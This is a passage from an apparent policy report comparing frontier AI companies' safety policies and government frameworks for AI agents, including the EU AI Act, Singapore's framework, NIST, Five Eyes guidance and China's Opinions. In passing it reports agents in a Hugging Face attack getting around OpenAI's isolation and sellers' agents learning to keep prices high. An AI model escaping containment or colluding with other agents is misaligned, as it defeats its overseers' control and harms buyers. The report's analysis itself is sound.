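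Developers also have what regulators lack: unreleased models, training data and staff who see how agents behave in daily use. An agency that had fixed a test for automated research in 2023 would probably have chosen tasks that agents now complete easily. Anthropic itself says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed the company's thresholds.

Voluntary access can also produce real scrutiny. Anthropic let METR see private data and publish conclusions that contradicted Anthropic's own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) separately reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but redacted nothing. Anthropic also promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200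 employees, who could object if the public version misled readers.

### The case against

The same flexibility lets companies weaken their promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 replaced this with measures that Anthropic will take regardless of what other companies do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

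Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one careful company pauses, the least careful ones could set the pace of AI development. The argument is serious, but any company can make it about its competitors. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025, saying it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that eight companies' policies include conditions for halting development and twelve include provisions for updating the policy.

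A company may also revise a threshold as it gets close to meeting it. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that its research threshold would not apply if the pace of progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company said the threshold is meant to capture self-reinforcing acceleration, which is a reasonable aim. But the change made the threshold harder to meet, a few months before Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet it.

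Companies also assess their own models, and outsiders have questioned the results. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI judged that its models had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not count, OpenAI needed to explain "how this threshold works". Outsiders could not settle the matter because the definition of Critical is unclear about how severe an attack must be.

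Companies sometimes report their own failures. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It responded partly by lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six. With an outside regulator, Anthropic would have had to argue that less frequent tests were better than rushed ones, though the regulator might have agreed.

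Critics therefore want someone other than the developer to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that independent evaluators should decide, and notes that outside bodies tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. Anthropic takes a similar position in its policy, which says it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

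## How do government frameworks for agents compare?

Few governments have written rules or advice specifically about AI agents. The most important frameworks are the EU's AI Act, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, NIST's programme of agent standards in the United States, China's Implementation Opinions on agents, and security guidance from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the AI Act is a statute with fines, and it entered into force in 2024, before agents were common products.

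### How the EU AI Act reaches agents

The AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's FAQ entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes an agent as something that can take in information from its environment and act in ways that may affect it. This description is broad enough to include a thermostat, and it has no legal force. The Act's duties depend on its definitions of an "AI system" and a "general-purpose AI model", which the Commission considers wide enough to cover agents.

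Several of the Act's rules can therefore apply to an agent:

- The Act bans AI that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. A sales agent that pressured confused elderly customers into buying could break this ban, which is already in force.
- Developers of general-purpose models have duties that depend mainly on training compute. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk partly because of its autonomy or its use of tools.
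- Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design agents that deal with people to disclose that they are AI.
- From 2 December 2027, agents with "high-risk" uses, such as choosing between job applicants, will need safeguards that include human oversight. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. A briefing by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, explains that many of the technical standards that companies need in order to comply are still unfinished.

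### Why use matters more than autonomy

An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and critical infrastructure. The list does not include buying bearings. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.

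Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement does not change a system's classification. Suppose the manufacturer has two agents. One can spend from the company's bank account without approval, and the other scores job applicants for a manager who reviews every score. Only the second is high-risk under the draft, although the first could do more financial damage in a night. The Act requires human oversight of the second agent because of its purpose, regardless of how independently it works.

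The draft also covers companies that divide a high-risk task among several agents. Suppose one agent collects job applications, a second scores them and a third books interviews. If their combined output materially influences who gets the job, the Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system. The booking agent could stay outside only if it were genuinely separable and did not affect the decision. This would close a loophole, but only for agents that serve a high-risk purpose together, so it would not cover the two purchasing agents that both reordered bearings.

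Agents that can do almost any office task are harder to classify. Under the draft, an agent may count as high-risk if its provider advertises it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission adds that excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. This puts heavier duties on the most general agents, which no single sector's regulator could cover. But it gives providers a reason to sell a general agent under a narrow label such as "purchasing assistant".

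The customer could then acquire duties without noticing. If the manufacturer told its purchasing agent to choose between applicants for a warehouse job, the manufacturer would have changed the agent's intended purpose and could take on the provider's duties. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), but even these will not bind the courts.

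### Disclosure to people, but not to other agents

The duty to disclose comes from Article 50 of the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or make purchases. Such an agent should disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will deal with people should design it to disclose that it is AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at important steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

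If the purchasing agent emails a sales representative, it should introduce itself as an AI acting for the manufacturer. The duty does not apply if it sends the same enquiry to the supplier's sales agent and nobody is meant to read the exchange, because the guidelines exclude such background calls between AI systems. A separate duty to mark AI-generated content has a similar exception, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. As a result, Article 50 does not cover the exchanges in which sellers' agents might learn to keep prices high.

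Naming the principal is a form of agent identifier with a weak legal basis. Article 50 requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI. The guidelines add the principal's name, but they are not binding. They apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them in every official language, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). A provider could therefore argue in court that the law does not require the name.

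The duty falls on the provider, here the service firm that built the purchasing agent, even if the firm is outside the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A small service firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000, and a developer with a turnover of €2 billion up to €60 million.

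National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible for agents whose provider also built the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, so a supplier could complain if it discovered it had been negotiating with an undisclosed agent.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

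Singapore launched its framework on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* summarises the framework and describes agents as systems that can independently plan, reason and act to achieve a user's objectives. The framework applies to every organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them.

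*Singapore Launches Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes recommendations in four areas: risk assessment, human accountability, technical safeguards and transparency towards users. For the purchasing agent, the manufacturer might estimate the damage from a wrong order, name a manager responsible for the agent's spending, set a hard limit in the payment tool and tell staff what the agent can do.

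The framework also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated results too readily. The testers in Anthropic's study who approved most of the dangerous commands may have shown this bias. Naming an accountable manager helps little if the manager approves orders just as readily.

The framework is voluntary and sets no penalties, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Nobody would check beforehand whether a company was following the advice, but a company that ignored it and then caused a loss might find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

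A government can revise a voluntary framework quickly. Singapore updated its framework on 20 May 2026, four months after launching it, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The EU's Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, even though legislators hurried to finish it before the original deadline. Singapore's framework also directly addresses deployers, who usually decide what an agent may spend and when it must ask for approval.

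### NIST's standards and the Five Eyes guidance

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes agents as AI "capable of autonomous actions". ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts: helping industry develop standards and helping the United States lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. NIST's October tenets also address agent identity.

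The initiative places no duty on anyone, but its standards could become compulsory indirectly. For example, a government buyer could accept bids only from companies whose agents meet a NIST standard. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects the standards to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions, and advises institutions to help shape them early.

NIST wants organisations to adopt agents widely and with confidence. On 1 May, three months after its initiative began, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced more cautious guidance, "Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services". It did so with the National Security Agency and agencies from the other four Five Eyes countries. The guidance recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies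 Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026).

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The guidance, as quoted by TinyFish, a technology company, says organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", and should put resilience, reversibility and containing risks ahead of efficiency in the meantime. NIST's work is meant to supply some of the missing standards. But the guidance sets no test for when standards are mature enough, so a company eager to expand its use of agents could decide that for itself.

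The guidance mainly addresses organisations that run high-impact systems for governments and critical infrastructure, but Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* expects others to adopt it too. One of the guidance's examples is a procurement agent, as Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* notes, so it is relevant to the manufacturer. The guidance would probably allow an agent that orders $4,000 of bearings from approved suppliers if the orders could be cancelled, but it would not allow one with free use of the company's bank account.

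### China's Implementation Opinions

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry published a policy document on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides an English translation. The document defines agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Unlike the AI Act, it treats agents as a separate subject of policy.

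The Opinions call for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision. If they applied to the purchasing agent, the boundaries might look like this:

| Kind of decision | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Only the user may decide | Raising the monthly spending limit |
| The agent may decide if the user authorises it | Ordering bearings for $3,900 |
| The agent may decide alone | Choosing which approved suppliers to ask for prices |

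The user would keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and to overrule them. The Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in which row, and the strictness of the rule depends on that choice. If regulators let companies put large payments in the bottom row, the rule would restrict very little.

Supervision would depend on the sector an agent works in and how much harm it could do. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide which uses to permit and could require companies to register their agents, have them tested and recall faulty ones. For office work and entertainment, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reports to the authorities, and rules set by platforms and industry. The purchasing agent would probably get this lighter treatment.

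The Opinions go further than the other frameworks on interaction between agents. They propose exploring registration platforms that would give agents digital identities, let other agents find them, and record what they can do and who developed them. They also call for research on payments and on resolving conflicts between agents. If the platforms worked across companies, they could help the manufacturer identify who was behind an unknown seller's agent. They would also give the authorities a central record of who runs which agents, which would carry the usual privacy risks of such a register.

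The Opinions are detailed but may not bind anyone. They mostly instruct officials to develop rules, standards and tools, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them "implementation guidelines". Companies' duties would come from existing laws and from measures that regulators adopt later. The Opinions also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees developments in July 2026 on ethics, agents and humanlike AI as a shift from broad principles to detailed, risk-based rules.

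Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts think American fears of runaway agents are based on the assumption that agents have unlimited resources and permissions, which people can restrict with compute quotas, credit ceilings, access controls and shutdown systems. These limits are sensible but work only if agents cannot get around them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around OpenAI's attempt to isolate them.

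### The five frameworks side by side

In the table, "silent" means that the framework has no duty or main recommendation on the subject.

| Framework | Does it bind? | Compute | Autonomy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines; the guidelines on it do not | Training thresholds for model developers; silent on inference | Human oversight of high-risk uses from December 2027; autonomy can count towards designating a model | Disclosure to people; silent on exchanges that stay between agents |
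| Singapore's framework | No | Silent | Human accountability and technical safeguards | Transparency towards users; dealings between agents are not one of its four areas |
| NIST's initiative | No | Silent | Indirectly, through security research | Common protocols and agent identity |
| Five Eyes guidance | No | Silent | Low-risk tasks, restricted access, reversible actions | Indirectly, by containing failures |
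| China's Opinions | Not by themselves; regulators can impose duties | No threshold; supervision depends on use and impact | Three kinds of decision, with the user able to overrule the agent | Registration, identities and protocols, mostly still to be developed |

Across these frameworks, binding law mostly covers models and their uses, and leaves autonomy and interaction largely to guidance. The main exception is the AI Act's human oversight requirement, which will be a binding limit on autonomy, but only for high-risk uses. China could become another exception if its regulators turn the boundaries between decisions into enforceable rules. The only binding rule on interaction covers agents that deal with people.

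This pattern arises because legislators have attached duties to the facts that are easiest to establish in advance. An authority can find out how much compute went into a model, or what its provider advertises it for, before anyone uses it. Autonomy depends on settings that a deployer may change every week, and interaction depends partly on agents that belong to someone else. But an authority can learn little from compute or advertised purpose about how an agent will behave once it is connected to a payment tool and to other companies' agents.

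The differences between the definitions have limited practical importance. An agent that asked permission at every step might not count as acting "independently" in Singapore, but the guidance there is voluntary, so there would be no reason to go to court over it. In the EU, duties do not depend on the word "agent". The definition would matter most in China if regulators began to require registration, because a company could then avoid registering by arguing that its product was not an agent.

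### What the manufacturer has to do

Suppose the manufacturer buys its purchasing agent from the service firm and uses it only to order goods. Its position would differ between the EU, Singapore and the United States:

| | Must do | Should do | May ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Take steps to help staff understand AI; avoid prohibited uses; obey ordinary law | Keep the agent's disclosures switched on; restrict it to purchasing | High-risk rules, while the agent only buys goods; duties on model developers |
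| Singapore | Answer for the agent's actions under ordinary law | Assess risks, make a person accountable, install safeguards, inform users | The framework itself, though ignoring it could count against the company in a dispute |
| United States | Honour orders that bind it; obey other ordinary law | Restrict the agent's access and keep its actions reversible; adopt relevant NIST standards | NIST's initiative, unless a contract or regulator requires its standards; state laws on frontier developers |

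None of these frameworks would legally require the manufacturer to cap the agent's spending, approve its orders or keep a log of them. The EU has the only binding AI law of the three, but the duty it places on this deployer is mild. According to White & Case, the Omnibus softened it, so companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. In all three places, the manufacturer's strongest reason to control the agent is that the company might have to pay for bearings it doesn't want.

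Small changes to the facts could change how EU rules apply. The manufacturer would be the provider, and would have to build in the disclosures, if it built the agent itself and put it into service under its own name. The supplier's sales agent could also become high-risk if it decided which customers may buy on credit. Under the draft guidelines, it would be high-risk if it was intended to evaluate the personal finances of self-employed customers, but not if it assessed only companies' accounts. The same software could therefore need extensive safeguards for self-employed customers and no special ones for companies.

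In the United States, the manufacturer's customers might have more influence than the government. A power company that followed the Five Eyes guidance could require its suppliers to restrict their agents' access as well. The manufacturer would then have to comply or lose the business, even though the guidance wasn't addressed to it.

### Is existing law enough?

The main disagreement is whether governments should apply existing law to the companies that deploy agents or write new rules for agents. British regulators supported applying existing law in their joint statement on personal agents. The European Commission also thinks its existing definitions are sufficient, though it calls its views preliminary and may develop further strategies if agents create risks that current rules do not address.

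The best argument for relying on existing law is that it makes a company responsible for a result, whatever tool produced it. If a manufacturer mistakenly promises to pay for 5,000 bearings, it should not matter whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an agent made the mistake. A law for agents would need to define them, and companies could then redesign their products to avoid the definition. For example, if the law covered only agents that act without approval, a company could add an approval button that staff pressed without reading.

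Existing law can also adapt faster. In 2026 the Commission explained, without amending the Act, how Article 50 applies to agents that make purchases. By contrast, the EU had to postpone its high-risk rules because companies lacked the standards they needed to follow them. Technical standards for agents are at an even earlier stage, so a detailed law on agents passed now might have the same problem.

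Supporters of new rules can reply that holding companies responsible after the event is not enough. A court can order a company to pay only if someone can identify the company, prove what its agent did and show that this broke the law. Existing law does not create the identifiers and logs that would make this possible. A single company has little reason to build them for everyone, and they are of little use until other companies adopt them.

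Interaction between agents strengthens this argument. Courts applying competition law usually look for an agreement or some other coordination between companies, so they might struggle to apply it to suppliers whose agents had each learned to keep prices high. A rule requiring marketplaces to monitor agents' prices could deal with this directly.

A narrower dispute is whether the AI Act covers agents' actions at all. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition might not capture what agents do autonomously (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The Act defines an AI system by its ability to generate "outputs", and Netskope's *Agents and the EU Act* notes that the Commission had avoided deciding whether an agent's actions count as outputs. When an agent orders bearings, the order is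 an action, but the model also had to generate the decision to place it.

The doubt is reasonable, but the definition probably does apply. It covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", and its examples of outputs include decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Choosing a supplier and sending an order fits that description well. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, so a provider facing a large fine would have reason to challenge this reading in court.

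The case for relying on existing law is stronger when an agent works inside one company, because the company can set the limits, keep the logs and pay for the damage, and regulators can explain its duties through guidance. New rules are easier to justify where agents from different companies interact, since no single company can create the shared identifiers, records and emergency procedures they need. These rules could be narrow. For example, a law could require any agent that enters binding contracts to carry a verified identifier, without regulating every product called an agent.

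Supporters of existing law also tend to understate the difficulty of working out how its rules fit together. The law firm Steptoe describes the EU's rules for agents as a "layered and overlapping set" of legal instruments. A large bank can pay lawyers to interpret them, but the manufacturer may just trust the service firm's assurance that its agent complies.

### When agents cross borders

Suppose the manufacturer is in Germany, the firm that built its agent is American and the supplier is Chinese. The AI Act applies to the American firm because it offers the agent in the EU. The Act applies less clearly to the supplier's sales agent. Under the Commission's guidelines, a foreign provider would not have the disclosure duty in Article 50 merely because someone in the EU used its system in an incidental or unforeseeable way. If the sales agent had only answered an unexpected enquiry from Germany,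 its provider might not have to disclose anything. Article 50 might not cover the exchange anyway, because only machines took part.

If the order went wrong, the American firm would have the activity logs, and a future Chinese register might hold the identity of the supplier's agent. None of the five frameworks gives the manufacturer a right to combine this evidence. A dishonest operator could exploit this by running its agents from wherever the rules were weakest.

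In *Shaping global governance of AI agents*, written for the Brookings Institution, Signé and Yee Amezaga discuss how agents strain existing governance models and what practical oversight should look like. International proposals like this would add most where a country cannot solve the problem alone. For the bearings order, the most useful additions would be an identifier that software in all three countries could check, a common log format, and a named authority in each country that could request records from the others.

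Geopolitechs argues that countries will probably need some basic consensus on safety protocols, logging, permissions and risk controls, even if full agreement is impossible. Without it, China and the United States could develop agents that cannot work with each other, much as the internet has partly split along national lines. A split would reduce some risks because failures would spread less easily between the two systems, but it would also prevent legitimate trade and make it harder for investigators to follow an agent from one system into the other.

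Technical standards may be easier to agree on than a treaty. Geopolitechs reports that the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has started an industry association for standards on how agents connect, identify themselves and receive permissions. The Chinese companies Huawei and Lenovo have joined, and the association plans to work with the W3C and the IETF, which set standards for the web and the internet. Companies could adopt these standards before their governments reach any agreement.

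National rivalry is still an obstacle. The aims of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", while China's Opinions call for a larger Chinese role in international standards and promote Chinese protocols. In April 2026 China also blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to undo the deal, according to PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Governments that treat agents as strategic assets may be reluctant to share information about how they fail.

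The Five Eyes guidance shows that governments can agree on advice about agents, but those five were already close allies and none of them had to give up any authority. A common identifier would require more, because each country would have to trust the bodies that verify agents in the others. Even then, the identifier would only help the German manufacturer find out which company ran the sales agent. To recover its money, the manufacturer would still need a court that could hear the case and a judgment that the supplier's country would enforce.
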